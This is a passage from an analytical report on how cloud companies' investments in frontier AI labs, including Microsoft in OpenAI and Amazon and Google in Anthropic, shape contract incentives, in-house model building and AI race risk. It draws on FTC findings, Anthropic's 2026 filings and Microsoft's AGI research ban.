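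The staff covered three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. They withheld confidential details, so many of their findings concern "at least one" partnership without naming it. A term in one contract may be missing from the other two.

Two of the FTC's commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from its section on possible effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even the deals themselves. He advised readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns, though she thought the report left no doubt that the three cloud companies play a significant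 part in shaping AI markets. Neither commissioner disputed the staff's account of what the contracts contain, but their warning against drawing broad conclusions from the study also applies to conclusions about the AI race.

In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened merger inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It closed both before the FTC staff issued their report.

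### Revenue shares, consultation and launch dates

Press reports cited by the FTC staff say that the cloud companies also receive part of the labs' revenue, including some of what customers pay a lab directly. A revenue share pays the funder as soon as a model sells, so it rewards an early release more than a stake does, because the value of a stake also depends on how the lab does in later years. Microsoft's early deal, however, reportedly capped its share of OpenAI's profit at $92 billion, so growth beyond that point would have earned it nothing more through that share. OpenAI has since replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares.

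At least one contract lets the funder's executives advise the lab, and at least one entitles the funder to advance notice of important decisions. The staff noted that some funders have used such rights more than others. A funder could use them to ask for more testing as easily as for an earlier launch. A funder with its own models could also use advance notice to time its releases.

Some contracts cover model launches. One cloud company said its "core ask" was to get new models and updates at the same time as everyone else. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a model on its own before launching it on the funder's cloud. This might delay a release slightly if the funder needs time to prepare. But each new model also reaches the funder's business customers at once, which makes a release more profitable. Sales through cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue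 in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

### What the funder learns

The partnerships also give funders technical knowledge. FTC staff found that several funders had access to some of the labs' core technology, such as models and training methods. At least one could collect the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. In at least one partnership, employees of one company could work inside the other, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. Funders also saw business information, including weekly revenue trends in one case.

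This access can help the funders develop their own competing models. One cloud company wrote that it might miss the chance to develop the necessary technology if it waited for its own models to mature. Another respondent warned that funders could be "cloning" their partners' research.

According to one internal document, a cloud company's executives agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when the company had already invested in a lab. This is good evidence that at least one funder saw its investment as a replacement for in-house work, as the diversion argument supposes. But in another document, a cloud company described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, which suggests that a funder may only postpone its own spending and then resume with better methods. Because the staff hid the companies' names, the documents could come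 from different companies or from the same company at different times.

The break-even formula can take account of what the funder learns. Suppose that each dollar invested also gives the in-house lab knowledge worth *s* dollars of its own spending. The overall change in risk is then

*a* − (*d* − *s*) × *b*,

and funding lowers risk only if

*d* > *a* / *b* + *s*.

If a dollar adds half as much risk at the funded lab and *s* is 0.2, the break-even displacement rises from 50% to 70%. Nobody has measured *s*, but it is probably larger for a company with little experience training frontier models than for Google, which has done so for years. Some of the knowledge may be about safety, which would make the in-house lab less risky per dollar. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, a spokesperson promised regular meetings, partly to improve collaboration on safety and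 security.

Large deals may leave fewer chips for everyone else. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts. In most of the race models, fewer serious competitors would slow the race. The FTC staff also suggested that a funder might deliberately limit other labs' access to its chips, but they offered this as a possibility to watch. Ferguson and Holyoak objected to this kind of speculation.

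### The 2026 deals with Google and Amazon

The sums were much larger by April 2026, when Google and Amazon announced new investments in Anthropic within days of each other. Google's first $10 billion valued the company at $350 billion, Axios reported. In the announcements, the companies said little about the conditions for further payments, but Anthropic described them in filings later that year. The table combines the announcements with details of the filings from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

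| Term | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the start | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Further money announced in April | Up to $30 billion | Up to $20 billion |
| Further money still available in the October filing | Up to $20 billion, until December 2030 | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion |
| Main conditions | Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months; terms of certain compute agreements with third parties | Milestones for computing capacity |
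| Ownership limit | 14.99% | 12% |
| Compute announced in April | 5 gigawatts | Up to 5 gigawatts |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |

The money still promised shrank between April and October because the funders had paid some of it. Anthropic (2026) said that its May funding round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The other $10 billion probably came from Google, which would explain why $20 billion of Google's $30 billion was left. The October filing also describes an option for Google to buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, which EconoTimes notes would reduce the remaining amount if Google used it.

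Anthropic's promised spending, by contrast, rose. Its spending commitment to Amazon was $100 billion in the April announcement, but the filings set a minimum of $110 billion. The minimum for Google was about $114.5 billion in the first filing, on 26 October, and $121.3 billion in the amended one a week later. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031 for more of Google's type of chip, with part of that going to Google itself.

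Google's revenue condition gives Anthropic a reason to keep sales growing. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the published contract leaves out the figures, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the targets are. If Anthropic misses a target, Google may defer the payment, so the condition matters little while sales are booming. It would matter more if sales slowed, which could happen if Anthropic held back a model it thought was dangerous. Even then, the threat of a delayed payment is probably weak, because $20 billion is only about 15% of the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments Anthropic already had at the end of September.

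Amazon's condition concerns computing capacity. News reports in April described commercial milestones, which might have meant sales. Zinner writes that Anthropic has to meet the capacity milestones, but Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reads Amazon's quarterly report to mean that Amazon has to meet them. If Amazon has to deliver the capacity, Anthropic can get the money without releasing anything on schedule. The payments would then reward building data centres and give Anthropic less reason to rush a release than the April reports suggested. More data centres can still speed up a lab that is short of chips.

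A loan from the chip company Broadcom is tied even more closely to compute. Rijo reports that Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic as payment for chip rent, and the agreement forbids Broadcom from paying out any of the money in cash. So Anthropic can't use this loan to hire safety researchers, although the loan may free up other money for them.

### How much pressure the bills create

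The 2023 contract between Amazon and Anthropic put little pressure on Anthropic to increase sales. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, so Amazon's investment could cover the bill. The 2026 contract commits Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion, about six times the $18 billion that Amazon had invested by June. Anthropic has to get most of the rest from customers or other investors.

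Anthropic owes the minimum payments even if it doesn't need the chips. According to Zinner, it can end its agreements with Google and Amazon only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Including $44.9 billion for Microsoft, the three minimums come to $276.2 billion, or 31% of all the spending on compute and infrastructure that Anthropic has committed to. About $69.8 billion of the total falls due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. It also has staff and other costs, so its revenue would have to grow to cover all of this.

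Fixed bills also make it more expensive to lose customers. At its third-quarter rates of revenue and compute spending, Anthropic would have about $28 billion a year left after paying for compute. Suppose a rival releases a better model and Anthropic loses 30% of its revenue. The table shows how much would be left if Anthropic could cut its compute costs by 30% too, and if it could not cut them at all.

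| Case | Revenue | Compute costs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | $68 billion | $39 billion | $28 billion |
| 30% less revenue, compute costs also fall 30% | $47 billion | $28 billion | $20 billion |
| 30% less revenue, compute costs stay the same | $47 billion | $39 billion | $8 billion |

Figures are rounded. Anthropic's position is somewhere between the last two rows because it can cancel some of its contracts. But the more compute it has to pay for in advance, the more it loses by falling behind, which gives it a reason to hurry.

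In the short term, however, the bills don't force Anthropic to rush. Sean counts $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, enough to cover the coming year's commitments about twice over even with no revenue. Anthropic could therefore afford to delay a model by several months for more testing. It may also choose how to use the chips it has paid for. Using chips for safety research costs almost nothing extra if they would otherwise stand idle, but when chips are scarce, each test takes them away from customers or from work on the next model.

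SpaceX, whose own lab makes Grok, supplies Anthropic with compute on looser terms. SpaceX could receive up to $120.5 billion under the agreements, but from early 2027 either side can end them with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic wanted to slow down, it could give up this capacity, but it would still have to pay Amazon until 2036.

Amazon may have less reason to press for speed than its cloud contract suggests. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion in September, more than twice the minimum Anthropic must spend on Amazon's cloud. A serious accident could destroy much of that value, while a delay of a few months would probably cost Amazon far less.

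The data centres would also remain if a lab failed. One cloud company said in an internal document quoted by the FTC that it could rent the machines to others or use them itself if its partner ran out of money. This makes building on a large scale less risky for the funder, and it means that a funded lab's failure would not remove its compute from the race.

### Limits on the funders' control

Google and Amazon have no vote on how Anthropic uses any of this money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. If a partner sells its shares to a buyer unconnected with the company, the buyer generally gets voting shares instead.

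The ownership limits give Anthropic less protection. Fortune (2026) described Google's limit as a hard cap, but Zinner reports that each investor may waive its own. Amazon held 14.6% in November, above its 12% limit, perhaps because the 14.6% includes loans that had not yet become shares. If an investor can waive its limit at will, only its lack of votes keeps it from gaining control.

Other shareholders can't take over Anthropic either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term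 benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to value the shares less. A lower share price would make raising money more expensive, so investors can still put some pressure on the company without voting.

These rules protect Anthropic's decisions from its funders, but they don't ensure that those decisions are cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust looks better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down by itself and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. On this interpretation, Anthropic would have strong reasons to race even if its funders asked for nothing.

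A non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation. Microsoft therefore can't choose OpenAI's directors, despite its large stake. A company that owns an in-house lab can choose who runs the lab.

### When funders have used their influence

A funder can have influence without votes if the lab depends on it. For example, in November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and colleagues who wanted to follow him. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. According to FTC staff, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said during the dispute that even if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He added that Microsoft also had the people, compute and data.

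Microsoft's offer made it much harder for the board to carry out its decision. This suggests that a non-profit board may be unable to restrain a lab when the lab's staff and main funder object. But it isn't a clear case of a funder demanding speed. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, and Microsoft had good reason to prevent the collapse of a lab whose models it used in its own products.

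OpenAI was unusually dependent on one company at that time, because Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider. Moving to another would have been slow. FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that it was still moving its work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began. Anthropic has spread this risk. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them as a single pool. If one funder threatened to withhold chips, Anthropic could move some work to the others, though probably not all of it while chips are scarce.

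The FTC report quotes no funder asking a lab to train models faster or delay one for safety, though the staff removed so much text that this isn't strong evidence. It does cite an October 2024 article in The Information reporting that OpenAI's leaders had complained that Microsoft was too slow to supply them with servers.

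## Did companies that funded a lab hold back from building their own?

If investing in an outside lab replaces building one in-house, a company's own frontier work should shrink or stall after it invests. The internal documents in the FTC report contained evidence for both answers, and FTC staff had removed the companies' names. But enough is now public about Microsoft, Amazon and Google to compare each company's outside investments with what it built itself at the same time. Microsoft is the most useful case, because its contract with OpenAI restricted its own research and because court cases have made some of its internal emails public.

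### Microsoft before its first investment

*Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, explains why the company wanted to fund OpenAI. Scott wrote in June 2019 that he had become very worried about Google's lead. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce Google's language model BERT-large because its own computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. Microsoft's core deep learning teams were also very small, and Scott expected that even with more resources they would need time to learn to work at a larger scale. He thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

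Microsoft's in-house alternative was therefore weak when it first invested in OpenAI. If it had spent that initial $1 billion on its own teams instead, they might have used much of it to learn what Google and OpenAI already knew.

Satya Nadella replied that the email explained why he wanted the deal and why Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. He seems to have expected the work for OpenAI to improve Microsoft's own data centres, which an in-house lab could later use.

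### Chips for OpenAI instead of Microsoft's teams

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, Quartz (2026) reported. Nadella called the largest of these investments a "one-way door". According to GeekWire, which covered his May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, he said Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI. It had to accept that scarce computing resources would go to OpenAI instead of its own AI teams.

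Nadella acknowledged that supporting OpenAI took resources from Microsoft's own researchers. He had a reason to stress this in court, where he was defending the investment as a risk that nobody else would take. But Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI* traces the argument to his letters from 2022, two years before Musk sued. It is less clear how much frontier work Microsoft gave up, because the teams Scott described in 2019 worked on search, images and speech. Diverted chips count as displacement only if Microsoft would otherwise have used them to build rival frontier models.

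The investment also made Nadella worry about depending on OpenAI. In the 1980s IBM had let the young Microsoft keep the rights to the operating system for IBM's personal computers, and Microsoft went on to dominate the market. Nadella didn't want OpenAI to do the same to Microsoft. Oninvest reports that he described Microsoft as a thin layer on top of Nvidia's chips, with OpenAI holding all the intellectual property, and saw no sense in spending so much without controlling the company's future.

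After OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues. By the morning after his dismissal, it had set up a subsidiary for them, and it planned to take over the equity stakes of employees who followed him, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. One of OpenAI's co-founders estimated the cost at about $25 billion, nearly twice the $13 billion total of Microsoft's three investments. Microsoft dropped the plan when Altman returned. This suggests that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was a substitute for an in-house frontier lab at the time, since Microsoft was ready to pay for one as soon as OpenAI seemed likely to collapse.

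### The ban on Microsoft's own AGI research

Besides diverting chips, the contract barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and limited how much computing it could use to train a model, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in March 2024 to lead its consumer AI unit, told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of its size. The ban was to last until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

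Accounts differ on how broad the ban was. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) reports that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI at all, but TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban on developing AGI with OpenAI's research. Under the narrower ban, Microsoft could have started a frontier lab with its own methods. Suleyman's first-hand account supports the broader version.

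Neither version stopped Microsoft from building models. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) noted that the company had been developing smaller language models and image and voice systems. Cost was one reason. The Decoder reports that Microsoft began developing its own inexpensive models, including the Phi family, after OpenAI tried and failed to make a cheaper model, called Arrakis, for products such as the Bing chatbot. Suleyman's team also tried to reproduce OpenAI's models and complained that OpenAI was withholding technical information.

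In August 2025, two months before the ban ended, Microsoft previewed a language model called MAI-1 that it had trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This was well short of the frontier, but a serious effort for a company that had a partner to do the same work.

Other clauses gave Microsoft a reason to want its own lab. From 2019, OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology by deciding that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The 2023 deal added a second trigger, "sufficient AGI", which would end Microsoft's exclusive rights. The board could declare this once it judged, by a method Microsoft had to approve, that OpenAI's AI could earn investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, even if it had not yet done so. Microsoft therefore risked losing access just as the technology became most valuable, while the ban kept it from preparing a replacement.

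### How the ban ended

By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its business. The Decoder reported that Microsoft withheld it to get better terms. The two companies reached a new agreement that October, in which Microsoft supported the restructuring. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone has declared AGI, its models must stay within compute limits. OpenAI described these limits as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they were unlikely to hold Microsoft back at first.

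Microsoft also extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, including models made after AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.

A ban of this kind should appeal to anyone who favours funding as a way to divert money from in-house labs, because it uses the contract to increase that displacement. But OpenAI gave the ban up about five years early, when it needed something else from Microsoft. Any lab that keeps asking its funder for money or permission may have to make the same concession. Amazon and Google don't appear to have accepted a similar ban in their deals with Anthropic.

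Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract in April 2026, for at least the third time since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Amazon's new investment in OpenAI had conflicted with Microsoft's exclusive rights, and the Financial Times reported in March that Microsoft was considering legal action, index.vn recounts. The revision lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud company. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the products it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a cap that GeekWire, citing The Information, puts at $38 billion.

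SmarterX's *OpenAI's Microsoft License Goes Non-Exclusive* (2026) reported that the revision also removed the AGI clause. OpenAI's board could no longer end the licence early, so Microsoft had one less reason to build a replacement, but it kept building one.

### What Microsoft built afterwards

Suleyman announced a superintelligence team nine days after the October 2025 agreement. He told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft had been working towards AI self-sufficiency for about a year, so that work began while the ban was still in force. He expected it to take several years before the company was fully on a path to the frontier.

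Microsoft released seven in-house models in June, including its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft, 2026). In blind comparisons, people preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine*, though The Decoder (2026) described Microsoft as still catching up on reasoning. Microsoft trained the model without distillation, meaning that it did not use outputs from OpenAI's or any other model as training data, though its researchers may still have learned from OpenAI's methods.

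By July, Microsoft was using MAI models for tens of thousands of prompts in Excel and Outlook that it had previously sent to outside models. Wheatley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* that this was a small fraction of the total, since the company's Copilot assistant processes many millions of prompts a week. Stan reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still handled most Copilot traffic.

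In October Microsoft AI (2026) announced a much larger model, MAI-Base-2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*. Suleyman told staff that it beat the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the computing. He said Microsoft had made the comparison privately, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). The comparison covers only the first stage of training, and MAI-Base-2 still had to go through the later stages that would turn it into a product. By November OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and Microsoft AI was comparing its new coding model with that one.

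| Date | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft's own models |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | First $1 billion | Small teams, years behind Google |
| 2021 | Another $2 billion | |
| 2023 | Another $10 billion; the "sufficient AGI" clause | Starts on cheaper models such as Phi |
| August 2025 | Ban on AGI research still in force | MAI-1 preview |
| October–November 2025 | Ban ends; licence extended to 2032 | Superintelligence team |
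| April 2026 | Licence no longer exclusive; AGI clause removed | |
| June–July 2026 | | Seven MAI models; some Excel and Outlook prompts move to MAI |
| October–November 2026 | | MAI-Base-2; seven more MAI models |

The main training run for MAI-Base-2 took about 14.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $146 million at an assumed price of $10 each. That is roughly 0.1% of the $115.95 billion that Microsoft spent on capital projects in fiscal 2026, according to Ehsan's figures. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and later training, but it suggests that Microsoft no longer has to choose between supporting OpenAI and doing a frontier training run of its own. Supporting OpenAI probably displaced more of Microsoft's own AI work in 2022, when Nadella thought the company could build only one supercomputer.

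### Whether the contract prevented a lab or postponed it

The contract clearly did not stop Microsoft from eventually building a frontier lab. How long it delayed one depends on what Microsoft would have done without the contract. Until about 2022, a shortage of skilled staff and suitable infrastructure would have held the company back anyway. After ChatGPT's success, Microsoft had a stronger motive and plenty of money, so the ban probably mattered most between early 2023 and October 2025. The longest plausible delay is therefore about three years, and the actual delay may well be shorter, since Suleyman and several colleagues didn't join until March 2024.

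Microsoft finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 within a year after the ban ended, which suggests it already had much of what it needed. But methods for training large models had spread through the industry by then, so the same work might have taken much longer in 2023.

Even a temporary delay in Microsoft building its own lab could have eased the race for a while, because the leaders had one fewer competitor. But Microsoft was speeding up OpenAI throughout those years, and the lab it eventually built was much closer to the frontier than its 2019 teams had been. In most of the race models and experiments, a close rival makes the others hurry more than a distant one.

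Postponement also makes displacement hard to measure, because the result depends on when we stop counting. As an invented example, suppose that without OpenAI, Microsoft would have spent $4 billion a year on its own frontier models from 2023 to 2025 and $5 billion a year from 2026 to 2028. Having invested in OpenAI, it instead spends $1 billion a year in the first period and $7 billion a year in the second to catch up. By the end of 2025 it has spent $9 billion less on its own models, so displacement is 69% of its $13 billion investment. By the end of 2028 the difference is only $3 billion, or 23%. With a break-even point of one half, the same investment would seem to lower risk if we stopped counting at the end of 2025, and raise it if we stopped at the end of 2028.

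### Amazon built while it funded

Amazon kept building its own models after it funded Anthropic. It had announced its first family of general-purpose models, Titan, in April 2023, five months before it agreed to fund the lab. In November 2023, Reuters reported that Amazon was training a far larger model, code-named Olympus, and in 2024 the company reportedly aimed to beat Anthropic's Claude 3, having just put $4 billion into the lab. Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic in November 2024 and launched its Nova models less than two weeks later.

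This record suggests that funding an outside lab did not completely replace in-house development. According to press reports in 2024, however, Amazon turned to Anthropic's Claude for a new version of its Alexa assistant because its own software had struggled. Without Claude, Amazon might have tried harder to fix its own models, or licensed another company's.

Amazon's allocation of chips is another reason to suspect that backing Anthropic partly displaced its in-house work. In October 2025 Amazon opened a group of data centres with nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips, mainly for Anthropic. But Amazon might not have built data centres on this scale without such a large customer, in which case supplying Anthropic took few chips away from Nova.

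If Amazon had never funded Anthropic, it might have put some of the money into OpenAI sooner instead of into Nova. OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of Amazon's cloud services. When Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI the following February, OpenAI added another $100 billion of purchases over eight years, according to index.vn.

### Google had a leading lab first

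Google did not need Anthropic to reach the frontier. It already owned two of the world's leading AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, when it invested about $300 million in Anthropic in early 2023. It merged the two groups that April. In October it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in Anthropic, and in December it released the first Gemini models. It invested another $1 billion in Anthropic in early 2025.

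Nothing in these dates suggests that Google slowed Gemini to protect its stake in Anthropic, but the stake was so small that a slowdown would have been hard to see. Google invested a little over $3 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and early 2025, while Alphabet's capital spending in 2023 and 2024 was about $85 billion. Even if Google had taken all of this money from Gemini's computing budget, the cut would have equalled only about 4% of Alphabet's capital spending in those two years.

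ChatGPT's success also pushed Google to move faster during the same years. The extension of Gan's model predicted that a stake like Google's would lower its racing hurdle by almost a fifth, but alarm over ChatGPT could easily have outweighed that effect. The 2026 deals are a better test because the payments and promised compute are much larger. If Gemini's researchers start losing chips to Anthropic, Google may have to choose between them more openly.

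### Meta and Apple funded no frontier lab

If funding displaces building, we might expect companies without a stake in a frontier lab to build more. Meta had no such stake, and in July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and came close to the best models of the time on many tests. Microsoft and Amazon had each invested billions in outside labs by then, and neither had a comparable model of its own. When Meta later fell behind, it reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired heavily.

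But Meta had employed leading AI researchers since 2013, while Microsoft's technology chief was worried in 2019 about how small his company's teams were. Meta also doesn't run a cloud business that could profit from selling other labs' models. Either difference could explain why Meta built more.

Apple funded no frontier lab either, yet it trained mostly small models, many of them meant to run on phones. In January 2026 it agreed to base its next generation of models on Gemini, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. A company can therefore replace in-house work with a licence, without investing in a lab.

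| Company | First stake in a frontier lab | Own models before that | Own models since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2019 | Small teams, years behind | Mostly small models until 2025, then a frontier effort |
| Amazon | 2023 | Titan | Nova |
| Google | 2023 | Two leading research groups | Gemini, at the frontier |
| Meta | None | | Llama, then a new lab in 2025 |
| Apple | None | | Small models, then a Gemini licence |

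### Why funding and building grew together

All three funders ended up with larger in-house efforts than they had when they first invested, though investing may have delayed Microsoft's. Funding could still have replaced some in-house work, because several other factors could have increased both funding and in-house building at once.

When businesses want more AI, a cloud company earns more from hosting labs' models and from selling its own, so it has more reason both to fund a lab that will buy its computing and to train models itself. OpenAI's $250 billion order from Microsoft was nearly twenty times as large as Microsoft's $13 billion investment, so Microsoft may have been willing to fund OpenAI whatever it planned to do in-house. Microsoft's spending on OpenAI and on its own models could then rise together, even if each dollar for OpenAI left less for its own models.

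Hedging would produce a similar pattern. The Next Web described Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as possibly the largest financial hedge in corporate history, a bet that the company couldn't survive the AI era on its own. A company that doesn't know whether its own lab will succeed may want to fund an outside lab as well. Amazon, which holds stakes in two competing labs and also builds its own Nova models, fits this explanation well. Such a company might still have spent much more on its own lab if it had no stake in another.

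Finally, depending on an outside lab can lead a company to build its own models. Ehsan argues that MAI-Base-2 limits OpenAI's bargaining power, since Microsoft can answer more Copilot requests itself if OpenAI charges too much. Microsoft also keeps the margin it would otherwise pay a partner. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, called using a wider range of models "a margin improvement opportunity". Microsoft reportedly made the July changes in Excel and Outlook to save money, which fits this motive.

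Bargaining may have mattered most before October 2025, when Microsoft was building up its own team while negotiating to extend its access to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft kept building up the team after it had secured a licence until 2032, which suggests that lower costs and independence mattered in their own right. In an interview with Foley, Ali Farhadi described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission, which supports this reading.

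If dependence on OpenAI was a major reason Microsoft built the MAI models, funding OpenAI eventually increased Microsoft's in-house spending. Displacement would then be negative over the whole period, and the investment would have added risk at both labs. Nadella's 2022 letters make this plausible, because they show he was already worried about dependence before Microsoft made its largest investment. But ChatGPT would have given Microsoft a strong reason to build its own models even without a stake in OpenAI, as it did for Google and Meta.

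### Why the record can't give a displacement figure

To calculate how much each funder held back, we would need to know what it spent on its own frontier models and what it would have spent if it hadn't invested in another lab. The companies don't publish the first figure, and nobody can observe the second. Capital spending is a poor substitute, because the same data centres serve in-house researchers, funded labs and ordinary customers.

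Comparing the companies doesn't help much either, because there are so few that one more could change the apparent pattern. The three funders differed in talent, contracts and distance from the frontier. Meta and Apple, the two companies without stakes, made opposite choices.

Amazon and Google both kept training large models, so funding outside labs almost certainly did not replace all of their in-house work. It probably did replace some of Microsoft's for some years, given the diverted chips and the ban on AGI research.

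If the break-even point is one half, Microsoft's $13 billion lowered risk only if it replaced at least $6.5 billion of spending on the company's own frontier models. Altman has said that GPT-4, finished in 2022, cost more than $100 million to train, so Microsoft's small teams would probably have struggled to spend $6.5 billion on frontier models before 2023. By 2025, when leading labs were spending billions of dollars a year, a well-staffed Microsoft lab could easily have spent that much. The case that the investment replaced a large amount of in-house spending therefore depends mostly on the years between ChatGPT's release and the end of the ban, and on whether Microsoft could have hired enough experienced researchers then.

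## Building by hiring, and what moves when researchers move

Nobody knows whether Microsoft could have hired enough experienced researchers in 2023, but in March 2024 it hired almost the entire staff of Inflection, a start-up that trained its own models and ran a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft used a hiring deal, in which a company pays for a start-up's key staff, and often for a licence to its technology, without buying the start-up. Amazon and Google made similar deals within five months.

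### The parts of a hiring deal

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the deal, and its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the terms. Microsoft made individual job offers, including to the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It paid for a non-exclusive licence so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit, and it paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive claims over the hiring. It also increased Inflection's credit and temporarily lent back some of the engineers to keep the start-up running. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* put the licence at $620 million and the waiver at around $30 million. The total is about $9 million for each of Inflection's 70 employees, though the money did not go to them.

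Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people on the open labour market. The CMA disagreed, because the Inflection team brought projects, shared know-how and ways of working that Microsoft could not have got by hiring the same number of people who had never worked together. A deal like this can therefore save a company some of the years that Kevin Scott, in 2019, expected Microsoft's small teams to need. Microsoft had also invested in Inflection as an outside lab before absorbing most of it.

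The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection put little pressure on its competitors. Pi had few users, and rivals could easily copy its features. A weak competitor largely dropped out of the race, and its staff went to Microsoft, which had far more compute.

The table compares this deal with three others.

| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved | Models that followed | Who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
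| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Two co-founders and most of 70 staff | MAI | Suleyman was still Microsoft's AI chief in October 2026 |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Not disclosed | About two thirds of the staff, including five co-founders | Nova Act | One of the five co-founders by February 2026 |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both co-founders and some staff | Later versions of Gemini | Co-founder Noam Shazeer left in June 2026 |
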